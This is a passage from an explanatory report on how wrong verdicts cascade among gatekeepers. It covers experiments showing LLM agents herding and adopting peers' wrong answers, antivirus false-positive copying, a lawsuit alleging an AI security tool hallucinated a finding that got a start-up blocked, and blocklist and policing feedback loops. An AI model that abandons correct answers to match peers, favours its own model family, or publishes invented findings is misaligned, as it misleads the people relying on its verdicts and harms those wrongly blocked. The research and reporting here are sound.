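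Agents that run on one model may have similar tastes, so a high correlation with the first 30 does not by itself prove copying. But shared taste would also show up in the independent world and would produce the same hits in every world, so it can't explain why the worlds differed.

The results also don't show that agents abandoned their own opinions of the lyrics. An agent could recommend only the four songs it had chosen to read, so a popular song could win just because more agents read it. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. The reading limit therefore caused some of the effect, but a large effect remained without it.

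### Whether the crowd corrects itself

A song that gained an early lead by luck might lose it as more listeners judged it for themselves. To test this, the team split each world's sequence of choices into two halves and compared the ranking of songs in each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the second half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.77 in the second under weak influence, and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence.

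The models showed no such consistency. Some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues call these lasting departures "runaway cascades", although the differences between worlds generally levelled off or shrank over time. They caution that longer runs might have brought a correction.

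The comparison with people is rough because the human data come from the original experiment, and nobody has run the new version with people. People heard the songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded the ones they liked, whereas the models read lyrics, always chose four and made recommendations. The models also had no incentive to be accurate, and the songs had no correct rating. Each population ran on a single model, while real gatekeepers often run on different ones. Comparisons among the 13 models are firmer because they all did the same task.

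### Whether more capable models follow less

In the song experiment, models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general test of ability, followed the crowd less. The rank correlation between a model's score and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks to decline as models improve, and all 13 models they tested are already older than the leading models of late 2026. But lower susceptibility did not lead to reliable self-correction, and they warn that harder tasks, direct communication or rewards for agreeing could increase herding again.

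An experiment from May 2026 suggests the opposite. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues formed groups of agents that all ran on one model and gave each agent one of two opinions, such as a preference for tea or for coffee. A program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the others' current opinions and asked which of the two it supported. An agent's opinion could therefore influence the others, whose opinions could then influence that agent, which makes this a true loop between agents. More advanced models followed the majority more closely.

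Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all of the behaviour fitted one formula for the probability that an agent picks the first opinion:

P = ½ · [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second, h is the model's own leaning, and β is how strongly the model follows the majority. If the model has no leaning, β works much like the loop gain. A small majority fades when β is below 1 and grows until nearly all agents agree when β is above 1. When β is above 1 and the leaning is weak, the group can also stay stuck on the opinion the model leans against. At β = 2, for example, this can happen if the leaning is weaker than the pull of a 63-to-37 majority. The condition for getting stuck was met by more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

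The two experiments may have produced different results on capability because agents in the song experiment had lyrics to judge, while those in De Marzo and colleagues' opinion experiment had only a list of other agents' choices. De Marzo and colleagues also switched off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it. A capable model without evidence or room to reason may treat the list as a request to agree.

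### Questions with a right answer

A gatekeeper's verdict can be wrong in a way that a taste in music can't, so experiments with factual questions are closer to the gatekeepers' situation. In three studies from 2026, researchers asked models such questions after showing them answers from invented peers. The researchers wrote the peers' answers in advance, so the models couldn't influence them and no feedback loop could form.

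Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models. When a model had answered a question correctly on its own, they told it that several peers agreed on a particular wrong answer. The models switched to that answer on 23% of the questions in a broad knowledge test, 55% in a hard science test and 71% in a test of obscure facts. A single wrong peer changed 11% of the answers in the broad test. Models conformed most when they could not check the answer themselves. More accurate models conformed less on the two multiple-choice tests, but the number of parameters made no difference.

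A gatekeeper that never followed others would miss what they discover, so Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often a model that started with a wrong answer accepted a correct one from its peers. Five prompts designed to make models resist wrong peers, including one that asked them to reflect, made them less willing to accept correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning improved both resistance to wrong answers and acceptance of correct ones on subjects where a model could work out the answer, such as mathematics, but it brought the same trade-off on the two harder tests.

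Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared how often peers' answers misled four small open models with how often they corrected them. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when six peers disagreed among themselves, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models fixed from 32.7% to 51.5%.

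The size of this gap depends partly on the design. Even in the divided group, three of the six peers gave the correct answer, which helped models keep or find it. The questions that a model first got wrong were probably harder, too. Models switched 56.8% of their initially wrong answers to the peers' wrong answer, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on agreement, because models that had made different errors ended up making the same one.

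### Groups that mix different models

The third study with invented peers, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), tested whether a model's response depends on who its peers appear to be. Twelve open-weight models answered questions after seeing seven peers agree on a wrong answer. With unlabelled peers, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. When the peers were labelled as GPT models, a different family from any of the 12, the rate fell to 6.9%. When they were labelled as members of the model's own family, the rate was 16.4%, but the increase over unlabelled peers could be due to chance.

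Mixing models from different developers might therefore weaken a cascade, if the agents know where each verdict came from. But the labels affected conformity regardless of the evidence. The meaningless labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green" reduced conformity to the other group even further, to 4.2%. Averaged over all the types of label, models followed their own group's error more often when an outsider gave the correct answer (21.4%) than when there was no outsider (16.7%). Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects and halved conformity to unlabelled peers.

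Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, built groups that mixed models. Seven agents judged whether news claims were true and exchanged verdicts for up to ten rounds, so an agent could be influenced by verdicts it had itself influenced. Groups that combined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o took longer to agree than groups with only one of them, and they were more accurate when most of the agents ran on GPT-4o, the stronger model. In groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, denser connections and greater weight on other agents' verdicts led to more high-confidence errors. Both models are now old. The researchers also chose the formula that combined each agent's verdict with those of its neighbours, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of that formula than about how readily the models conform.

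In another part of the study, a central agent received verdicts from two branches, one running on the same model as itself and one on a different model. When the central agent ran on GPT-4o, it agreed with 87% of the verdicts from the GPT-4o branch and 74% of those from the GPT-3.5 branch. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards arguments that resemble the central agent's own. But monoculture could also explain the difference, since two copies of GPT-4o would often agree without reading each other's verdicts. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to record the central agent's verdict before it reads either branch's.

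## How a false alarm spreads from one blocklist to others

Antivirus firms tested one another for copying long before researchers tested language models. In 2010 one firm publicised an experiment in which it had labelled harmless files as malicious and watched its competitors adopt the label. The experiment concerned runaway blacklisting, in which a listing spreads because each gatekeeper treats the others' listings as grounds for its own. Later evidence comes from a second firm's test, a dispute over alleged sabotage, and two cases around the start of 2026 in which other firms' security products cut an organisation off from its users.

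### How security firms exchange verdicts

Security products mostly check files and domains (the names of websites and servers). A scanner checks a file by comparing it with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, or by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage. Many systems blocklist a domain just because a malicious program contacted it in the sandbox, since the domain may belong to the criminals who control the program. Firms also publish "indicators of compromise", lists of the domains and file fingerprints that they associate with an attack, and other firms load these lists into their own products.

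A 2015 Reuters story, republished by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, describes how a sharp rise in harmful programs led firms to license one another's detection engines, swap malware samples and send suspicious files to aggregators. These practices spread errors in different ways. A firm that licenses an engine reproduces its maker's mistakes without reading anyone's verdict. An aggregator such as VirusTotal supplies the file along with everyone else's verdicts, so a partner can either examine the file or just count the flags.

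VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts* explains that the company issues no verdicts of its own and cannot change the ones it displays. It warns users against judging a file by the number of flags, since even five flags from 60 scanners do not automatically mean that the file is bad. The owner of a wrongly flagged file has to write to the maker of each scanner that flagged it, and VirusTotal lists contacts for more than a hundred makers. No company is responsible for a total such as "5 of 60", although readers can easily mistake it for a verdict.

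### Ten harmless files

In January 2010 Magnus Kalkuhl, a senior analyst at the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky Lab, described an experiment the firm had run to journalists in Moscow. Kaspersky had reported ten harmless files to VirusTotal as malicious. Within a week and a half, other companies had flagged all ten, and as many as 14 companies had followed Kaspersky's lead.

Accounts of the test disagree about who made the files and how many there were. Reuters reported that Kaspersky created ten. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), the blog of the journalist Brian Krebs, refers to the Reuters story but attributes the ten files to a German computer magazine. In a statement printed in Quartz's *The Russian internet security firm Kaspersky is accused of sabotaging its rivals*, Kaspersky described the test as its own and said it had uploaded 20 files. That is good evidence that Kaspersky ran the test, though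 a magazine may have helped prepare it. Both numbers could be right if Kaspersky uploaded 20 files and put the false label on only ten, keeping the rest for comparison, but neither Reuters nor Kaspersky describes such a design. With that design, if the unlabelled files had stayed clean, the label would almost certainly have caused the other flags.

Even without a comparison, copying is the most likely explanation for most of the flags, because the files contained nothing harmful. But some of the 14 companies may have licensed Kaspersky's engine, and others may have had sensitive detection rules that misfired on unfamiliar files.

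The result is evidence of spread in one direction, from Kaspersky to its competitors. The test could not have revealed a loop, because Kaspersky had chosen its label deliberately and would not have revised it when others agreed. To look for a loop, the firm would have had to remove the label and see whether its own automated systems put it back after reading the other scanners' verdicts.

The demonstration was controversial, and a reporter from The Register asked Kaspersky and its competitor ESET about it. Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley then published a joint statement on Securelist, *Cascading false positives*. They agreed that false positives pass from one vendor to the next, but they did not blame VirusTotal. Its operator at the time, Hispasec, had never endorsed using the service to confirm that a sample was malicious.

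Kalkuhl and Harley worried most about the effect on comparative tests, in which magazines and laboratories rank antivirus products by how much malware they catch. If a tester builds its malware collection from files that many scanners flag, a harmless file can enter the collection once enough scanners have copied a false label. A scanner that correctly clears the file then scores lower, which gives its maker a commercial reason to flag it too. Kalkuhl and Harley wrote that vendors were spending time on detecting samples that did not belong in a test. In principle this is a loop, since flags determine what goes into the collection, the collection determines the rankings, and the rankings give vendors a reason to flag more files. Their statement gives no measured example of it.

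### A wrong name that spread with the flag

The antivirus firm Panda Security kept a more detailed record of a single false alarm in 2010. It had published a small harmless file in March so that customers could check whether their software was reaching Panda's servers. Panda had manually set the servers to report the file as malicious, which gave customers a visible response. On 20 March, Kaspersky's scanner flagged the file as Bredolab, a family of malware to which it had no connection. Panda then logged 22 more products that flagged it, some of them from the same maker:

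| Period in 2010 | Products that newly flagged the file | Of these, products that called it Bredolab |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 March | 6 | 5 |
| April | 8 | 5 |
| May | 8 | 4 |

The name is stronger evidence of copying than the flags are. Several scanners might independently find an unfamiliar file suspicious, but they would be unlikely to pick the same wrong family. The names that Fortinet and QuickHeal used even contained the three-letter code from Kaspersky's label, "djl". Shared engines probably account for some of the other matches. For example, Authentium and F-Prot appear in the log on the same date with an identical name that no other product used. (A later section covers systematic ways to separate copying from shared models.)

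It isn't clear from the log why Kaspersky's scanner flagged the file. Kaspersky may itself have copied Panda's "malicious" verdict, which was already visible, or its automated analysis may have made a fresh mistake. In either case, the log shows the false alarm spreading in only one direction. Panda had set its verdict by hand, so other firms' flags could not strengthen it, and Kaspersky had withdrawn its label by early June. Panda also pointed out that consumer versions of these products have further checks, such as lists of known safe files, which might have stopped some of them from blocking the file on a customer's computer.

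Kaspersky had publicly complained about copycats two months before its scanner made this mistake. Panda advised firms in that position to take care not to start "false positive rumors".

### Dr.Web's test

Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, ran its own test in 2012 or earlier. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the firm sent slightly modified clean files to an antivirus testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. The laboratory soon reported that seven products had flagged them. A week later, half of the antivirus products were flagging the two files Dr.Web was following.

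Dr.Web never flagged the files itself, so its verdict could not have prompted the first false positives. The test therefore began more like a real false alarm than Kaspersky's did, but it is weaker evidence of copying, because a modified copy of a clean file can look like software someone has tampered with, and several scanners could have made that mistake separately. The account also rests on Sharov's memory of an old experiment. It is compatible with one-way spread from the first seven products to the rest. Loops among the products are also possible, but Dr.Web would have needed a dated record of every product's verdicts, and the reasons for them, to detect any.

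Sharov blamed firms that had never paid for proper checking. In Sharov's view, a good antivirus company needs a large hidden infrastructure of people, machines and databases to test incoming files and compare them with known clean ones. Some companies had gained top market share without it by looking at what others detected.

### The sabotage allegation

In the 2015 Reuters story, two anonymous former Kaspersky employees made a much more serious claim. They said the company had secretly tricked rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging important files on their customers' computers. They said this had gone on for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013, and that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks to punish firms that seemed to be copying the company's work. By their account, engineers altered common software to look infected and submitted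 it anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping rival scanners would also flag the genuine version. They said Microsoft was a target because many smaller firms followed its detections.

Someone was certainly putting malicious code into copies of legitimate files. Dennis Batchelder, who directed anti-malware research at Microsoft, recalled that one day in March 2013 many customers complained that their antivirus program had quarantined the code for a printer. Batchelder took about six hours to find the cause, a copy of the printer code that someone had altered in this way. Microsoft's team later found thousands of altered files. AVG's former chief technology officer described waves of bad samples about four times a year for about four years, and Avast's staff found a wide range of altered network drivers.

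None of these firms identified the attacker, and Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to the printer incident. Kaspersky called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said that it had also been a victim, in 2012, and that the leading vendors had met privately in Berlin the next year to discuss the attacks. It told Reuters that it had been tricked into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Sharov, who had little commercial reason to defend Kaspersky, was also unconvinced and questioned the timing of the story, since relations between Russia and the United States were worsening. There is good evidence that the attacks happened, but the accusations against Kaspersky come from two anonymous people.

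In the printer attack, Microsoft's scanner examined the altered file, correctly found malicious code in it, and then flagged the genuine file because the two looked alike. The false alarm came from evidence the attacker had corrupted, not from copying another firm's verdict. Other firms may then have followed Microsoft, as the former employees said they tended to, which would be one-way spread. Nobody has reported that those firms' verdicts in turn influenced Microsoft.

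By 2015, security executives were telling Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem. One reason was that firms were less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and spent more on checking. AVG's former chief technology officer said the waves there had stopped after the company added special filters and improved its detection engine. The 2010 figures therefore probably overstate how readily antivirus firms now copy one another's verdicts on files.

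### The case for accepting other firms' verdicts

The amount of malware gave firms a practical reason to trust one another. In 2010 Panda wrote of tens of thousands of new variants a day, and in 2015 a reader of KrebsOnSecurity put the number at more than 100,000. If an analyst needed ten minutes for each of 100,000 files, a firm would need more than 2,000 analysts working eight hours every day. Automated analysis is much faster, but even Sharov admitted that Dr.Web could not collect all the world's clean files and sometimes produced false positives.

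In the comments on Krebs's article, a reader called Jarrad objected to vendors that follow another firm's lead without verifying files themselves. Kurt Wismer replied that firms which really work together each classify different samples, and that rechecking everything would only duplicate work. Of the files a vendor receives, those that a respected competitor has already classified are the least likely to be mislabelled.

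Wismer's argument is persuasive about speed, but it also implies that the number of flags means very little. If one firm examines a file and 13 others copy its verdict, all 14 firms' customers get prompt protection, but a laboratory compiling a test would be wrong to count the flags as 14 independent findings.

### MeetingTV and the DarkSpectre report

On 30 December 2025 the threat-intelligence firm Koi Security published a report attributing several campaigns of malicious browser extensions to one Chinese group, which it named DarkSpectre. The Hacker News' *DarkSpectre Browser Extension* (2025) reports that the campaigns affected more than 8.8 million users over more than seven years. One campaign, Zoom Stealer, collected links, passwords and other details of online meetings. According to CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*, Koi's list of indicators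 of compromise included a domain belonging to MeetingTV, an American start-up that runs video meetings and webinars.

Other organisations quickly passed on Koi's findings. Three days after Koi published them, the United Arab Emirates' national cybersecurity body issued an advisory, UAE Cyber Security Council's *DarkSpectre Browser Extension Threat Campaign* (2026), with a list of indicators attached. The council told recipients to block known malicious domains and to share the information with their subsidiaries and partners. It wrote that it "has observed" the campaign, but cited only Koi's report. The group's entry in Malpedia's malware catalogue, *DarkSpectre*, also cites only Koi's report. An analyst who found DarkSpectre in the report, the advisory and the catalogue could easily count three sources for one firm's findings. MeetingTV does not appear in the advisory's text, so the advisory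 illustrates how such lists spread but does not establish who blocked the company.

MeetingTV says that the blocks started almost at once. *Incident 1587* (AI Incident Database, 2026) dates them to 31 December, based on that allegation. *Palo Alto-Owned KOI Security Accused Of Publishing AI Hallucinated Findings* (Asokan, 2026) lists Verizon, Avast and Cloudflare among the firms that the suit says blocked MeetingTV. The complaint also describes automatic blocks by corporate firewalls and defence contractors, and says that the blocks effectively destroyed the business. Michael Robertson, MeetingTV's founder and chief executive, said that Koi never contacted the company and that MeetingTV's staff did not know why its sites had become unreachable.

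MeetingTV asked Koi to update the report and to contact the other vendors. On 12 February 2026, according to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings*, Koi removed one MeetingTV domain. It explained that the domain had appeared in code that its researchers analysed, but that there was "no evidence that this domain is connected or related in any way" to the attackers. By early June, scans that Axios reviewed showed that some vendors had reduced their label from malicious to medium risk while others had not. (The next section examines why listings outlast such corrections.)

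### The lawsuit and Koi's defence

On 18 March 2026, in a federal court in Southern California, MeetingTV sued Koi's American and Israeli companies, its chief executive, its chief technology officer and the two researchers who wrote the report. In May, MeetingTV amended its complaint to add Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company that had bought Koi in April for a reported $400 million. MeetingTV wants compensatory and punitive damages and, according to Techzine's *Koi Security sued over alleged AI-generated report*, a retraction.

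TechRadar's *The false attributions were the direct product of Koi’s unsupervised reliance* (2026) reports that the complaint blames Koi's analysis platform, Wings, for inventing the connection and Koi for publishing it without enough human checking. The complaint also alleges that Koi published the report during the acquisition talks to show off its AI, according to SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations*.

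The main support for the claim that AI produced the disputed finding is a browser extension called "Twitter X Video Downloader", which Koi's report used to connect the Zoom Stealer campaign to DarkSpectre. MeetingTV says the extension did not exist. In Axios's more cautious account, MeetingTV could not match the extension to any of the identification numbers listed in the report, and says this gap could point to an AI error or some other fundamental flaw in the analysis. Koi does use AI to analyse extensions, but Axios found no direct evidence in MeetingTV's filings that AI produced the finding. An analyst could also have mistyped a number or left one out. Palo Alto Networks declined to tell Axios how Koi had used AI.

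In April, Koi asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the law protects cybersecurity research as speech, and that it never accused MeetingTV in its report of being the attacker. It also said the blocks might instead have come from earlier online complaints about MeetingTV, or from research in which another security firm, Proofpoint, had labelled the company malicious. Robertson told Axios that Proofpoint had settled the matter quickly.

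Koi's argument about what the report said may matter in court, where the judge can read the whole text, but it has much less bearing on an automated blocklist. A firewall that imports a list of indicators receives only the domain name, without the text that would tell a person whether the domain just appeared in the code or the company runs the attack. If the name is on the list, the firewall blocks it.

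The argument about other causes is stronger, because MeetingTV has to connect the blocks to Koi. The timing supports MeetingTV's case if the blocks began the day after publication, since old complaints would not explain such a sudden change. The Proofpoint label could explain some of the blocks, depending on when Proofpoint applied it and which firms import its verdicts. The best evidence would be the vendors' records of when they listed the domain and which source they used. MeetingTV has asked for early discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, to prevent anyone from deleting or obscuring that evidence.

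Koi had until 30 June to respond to the amended complaint, according to Axios. Palo Alto Networks, by then also a defendant, filed a motion to dismiss, CTech reports. The company argued that the report was "safety research, not competitive mudslinging" and that researchers need protection from defamation claims over honest mistakes on matters of public interest. Press coverage up to mid-July 2026 mentions no ruling on the motion.

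If MeetingTV is right about the cause, the spread went one way, with Koi publishing a verdict and other firms importing it. Nothing in the public record suggests that their blocks made Koi more confident, and Koi removed the domain while many of those blocks were still in place. The other firms may have reinforced one another afterwards, but that too would appear only in their records.

### MahsaAlert

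The last case was deliberate. Iranians abroad created MahsaAlert, a public warning service, to map protests, arrests and human rights violations in Iran, and it also issued wartime alerts to civilians. In February 2026, security products around the world began to block its domain. Filterwatch's *From Massacre to War* (2026), a report on digital repression in Iran, describes the cause as "domain poisoning". Without breaking into MahsaAlert's server, someone had planted evidence in real malware to make MahsaAlert's domain look like the malware's control server, then submitted the malware to public analysis services. Automated systems recorded the connection, and many security firms blocklisted the domain.

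Filterwatch relies on an investigation by a group called Raznet, so the two accounts do not confirm each other. Raznet's *Attack Without a Hack* includes a technical account by someone on the MahsaAlert side, who had access to the server but also an interest in showing that it was clean. The author looked for signs of a break-in and found none. When infected computers contacted the server, it returned the same public home page that any visitor would see, so it did nothing that a control server does. A firm that had tested the server's responses would have had reason to doubt the listing.

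Raznet reported that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Spamhaus and dozens of others listed the domain, and that the label had spread worldwide within 48 hours. Cloudflare, which delivered MahsaAlert's web pages to visitors, also flagged the domain and blocked it in two of its filtering services. MahsaAlert moved to a new domain because that was quicker than persuading each firm to remove the old one from its list.

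Raznet attributes the attack with "medium-high confidence" to a group working for a state or close to one. It bases this on circumstantial evidence, namely the choice of target and the professional quality of the malware. Filterwatch is more careful. It finds significant signs of a link to Iran in several of the incidents it covers, but it doesn't name the MahsaAlert incident as one of them.

In its technical account, Raznet also argues that once two or three firms had flagged the domain, others took those flags as corroboration, and the count became "self-reinforcing". A loop would look like this from outside, but Raznet offers no record of which firms read which others' verdicts. Its figures suggest a simpler explanation for much of the agreement. On VirusTotal, 52 of 72 antivirus engines correctly flagged the malware. Any firm that ran the file would have seen it contact MahsaAlert's domain,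 and could have made the same false inference without reading anyone else's verdict.

The agreement about MahsaAlert could therefore have come largely from shared evidence planted by an attacker, with some one-way spread as other products imported the listings. To show a feedback loop, Raznet would need to find a firm that raised its rating of the domain, or restored a listing it had dropped, because of verdicts its own listing had helped produce.

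## Lock-in: why a wrong verdict outlasts its correction

Some vendors still labelled MeetingTV malicious months after Koi had removed its domain from the published list. This is lock-in, where a verdict persists after the evidence behind it is withdrawn or disproved. In the two-gatekeeper example, lock-in came from a loop in which each listing was the grounds for the other. The documented cases have simpler causes and can all be explained without a loop.

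### Automatic listing, removal on request

Palo Alto Networks, Koi's new owner, detects an average of 1.6 million new malicious domains a day, and firewalls at more than 65,000 organisations use the results. To get a domain removed, a user has to notice the block and fill in a form, and a company researcher then investigates by hand. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Indicator of Benignity*, studied the 123,491 false-positive reports that users submitted from 2019 to 2024. The company accepted 121,073 (98%).

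Users were slow to complain. About 10% of the reports came within a week of the detection, 23% within 30 days and half within 120 days. These figures cover only reported errors. A user can also put the site on a local list of exceptions, which fixes the problem at one organisation but leaves the verdict in place everywhere else. Of the domain names reported, 97.7% drew only one report.

A report can be accepted even when the original verdict was right. Many of the sites belonged to small businesses that hackers had compromised, and the owners had cleaned them up by the time someone complained. The sites stayed blocked after the cleanup until a user asked about them.

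Palo Alto Networks also imports verdicts from outside sources, including VirusTotal, and Liu and colleagues attribute the errors on about a fifth of the cleared domain names to those sources alone. They suspect that verdicts also spread in the other direction, from the company to services such as VirusTotal, which would make a loop possible. But they did not test this, and they point out that similar detection methods could produce the same overlap.

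Other firms' publications can also keep a domain blocked on appeal. The company's guidelines count an article by a reputable security firm as evidence against a domain. Liu and colleagues reviewed the 2,418 rejected reports and found 957 for which the only such evidence they could recover was a mention in the company's collection of security blogs and articles. Those articles may well have been right, but an owner appealing a detector's mistake also has to overcome the published claim.

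*Mistaken for malware* (2023), by the developer of the website-building program soupault, describes the process from the owner's side. In June 2023 Quad9, a public service that translates domain names into network addresses, blocked soupault's website for its users because a security firm called Bfore.ai had flagged it. The developer checked the site, found no signs of a break-in, and wrote to Quad9, which promised to remove the block within four hours. Separate requests were needed for Bfore.ai and for BitDefender, whose scanner had flagged one of soupault's program files. The developer had to get BitDefender's contact address from VirusTotal. BitDefender never replied, but its scanner stopped flagging the file within two weeks.

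Bfore.ai withdrew its flag within a day but insisted that the flag was not a false positive. It warned that it would restore the flag if its software detected the same signals again, and that it had "no control on the downstream use" of verdicts it gave to VirusTotal. Two weeks later, after the developer's post attracted attention online, the firm admitted the mistake. A malicious site at the same hosting company had triggered the flag. Until Bfore.ai found that cause, its software could have restored the flag at any time.

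Bfore.ai also said it had removed the flag from its partners' blocklists. This is a simple form of recall, in which the source of a verdict tells every recipient to drop it. The case is weak evidence that recall works, because Quad9 had already agreed to lift its block.

Liu and colleagues tried to find errors before anyone complained. Their tool, IOBHunter, uses a language model to search the web for pages that identify a domain's legitimate owner. It then looks for other pages as evidence that those pages are trustworthy, and repeats this until it reaches a government website. In one example, it used a page on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's site as evidence for the business directory ZoomInfo, and ZoomInfo as evidence for a food company.

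In a two-month test in 2025, the tool found evidence of this kind for 6,571 of 15 million domain names that the company had detected as malicious. Researchers reversed 4,338 of the verdicts. That is about 2,170 reversals a month, compared with about 1,680 accepted user reports a month in the earlier period. Of the other names, 2,051 had legitimate owners but were involved in real attacks, and in 182 cases the tool was wrong, mainly because of language model hallucinations. But the method can't help an owner whom no trusted site mentions, and a reversal at one company does not reach firms that have already copied its verdict.

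Expiry dates would make many correction requests unnecessary. If every listing lapsed after 120 days unless the gatekeeper found fresh evidence, half of the blocks that users reported would have ended before users complained. Palo Alto Networks also accepted all 49 reports in which users argued that a detection was out of date. Neither figure measures how many dangerous domains would become reachable again. Each gatekeeper would also have to use its own fresh evidence, or two gatekeepers could keep renewing each other's listings.

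### Exclusion that removes the evidence

A gatekeeper can recheck a blocked website, but a lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem, in which the outcomes a learning system needs as labels exist only for the cases the gatekeeper let through.

Wrong rejections last longer than wrong approvals because a gatekeeper doesn't see how the people it rejected would have turned out. Suppose a lender mistakenly believes that half of all taxi drivers default, and rejects them all. No taxi driver can then prove it wrong by repaying a loan. If it mistakenly believes that taxi drivers always repay, it lends to them, and soon corrects the belief when some default.

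In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues mathematically modeled software that decides where to send police. Their model covers a single system that learns from data its own decisions produce, with no second gatekeeper. They note that hiring and lending systems have the same problem.

In the model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. They learn nothing about crime in the other area that day.

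If crime is equally common in both areas, the patrols should be split evenly, but the long-run split is random, and the starting balls determine the odds. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one area will receive more than three quarters of the patrols. With three red balls and one black, area A receives 75% of them on average, although it has no more crime than B.

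A small real difference has an even stronger effect. Suppose police find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols were assigned in proportion to crime, 52.4% would go to B. But B would then supply 54.8% of the new records, which would draw more patrols there and raise its share of the records further. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually approaches 100%.

Their correction is to discard records from each area in proportion to how often the police go there. Suppose both areas have the same crime rate of 10%, and A receives 900 of 1,000 patrols:

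| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 10 |
| Share of records discarded | 90% | 10% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9 |

The records that remain after the correction reflect the equal crime rates. Ensign and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California. For one pair of neighbourhoods, the correct share of patrols for the first was 56.7%. The uncorrected urn sent all patrols there, while the corrected one settled near that figure. The correction also worked on a simulated version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although the results varied widely between runs. The method assumes that police find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

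Letting records expire did not solve this problem. In one simulation, every record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, but the patrols still converged on a single neighbourhood because new records kept coming from the same place. Reports from residents, which arrive whether or not police are present, reduced the distortion without removing it.

Discarding records works only if the system has some from each group. The lender that rejects every taxi driver has none from that group, so it would have to approve a few at random. In the policing model, choosing patrols at random also leads to the right estimate. If the lender lent to 100 taxi drivers and five defaulted, it would have strong evidence against its belief that half of them default. It would lose money on those five loans and give up whatever it could have earned on safer ones. A second lender's records could supply the missing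 evidence more cheaply, but not if that lender had followed the first one's rejections.

### Fixed lifetimes and many readers

Some verdicts persist because the rules of a shared list keep them on it for a set time. An example is MATCH, Mastercard's database of merchants whose accounts have been closed by an acquirer, the bank or other firm that handles their card payments. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires an acquirer to add a merchant within five days if it ends the relationship and suspects one of several specified problems, such as fraud, insolvency or excessive chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute). Every acquirer must search the database before signing a merchant.

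According to Mastercard's *MATCH Pro* developer guide, a new entry becomes available to all other acquirers in real time. Any acquirer that searched for the merchant during the previous year receives an alert. Entries cover up to five of the merchant's owners as well as the business, so a listing can follow an owner to a new company. The search also returns names that sound alike, so the acquirer has to work out whether it has found the right merchant. Acquirers can connect the system to their automated decision models, according to Mastercard's *Support* page.

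Mastercard's rules allow an acquirer to accept a listed merchant, but Stripe's *Terminated merchant files* says that most payment processors reject such merchants automatically. *Mastercard Alert to Control High Risk Merchants (MATCH) Pro*, a December 2025 article in the payments trade magazine The Green Sheet, reports that many acquirers refuse listed merchants whatever the reason for the listing, and that merchants who do find an acquirer pay much higher rates. One firm's decision to close an account can therefore exclude a merchant from most of the market.

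The spread is one-way, because an acquirer may not list a merchant merely for already being listed. A loop could still form indirectly if a listing cost a business so much income that it became insolvent, which would give a second acquirer grounds to list it too. No published case of this is known.

The system automatically deletes entries after five years. Mastercard will remove one earlier if the acquirer reports that it made the entry by mistake, or if a merchant listed for poor card-data security now meets the standard. A merchant that has fixed any other problem has to wait. Chargebacks count as excessive if they exceed 1.5% of the merchant's Mastercard transactions and total at least $5,000 over three months. Three months of excessive chargebacks can therefore restrict a business for five years. Stripe describes a similar Visa database that keeps entries for five years and allows removal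 only for error.

Fixed terms are defensible because acquirers can lose money when a merchant commits fraud, and a fraudster could easily claim to have reformed. They also guarantee that a listing will end without a request, a guarantee soupault's developer did not have. But MATCH applies the same five-year term to a convicted gang's shop front and to a firm that ran out of money.

A MATCH entry can also stay in place after someone discovers it was wrong. The Green Sheet describes a payment processor that froze two of a merchant's accounts because it had misidentified transactions as unauthorised. The processor admitted the error and restored the accounts, but both MATCH entries remained until someone documented the mismatch. The magazine got this anonymised case from lawyers who handle MATCH disputes, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. The article describes removal from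 MATCH as rare.

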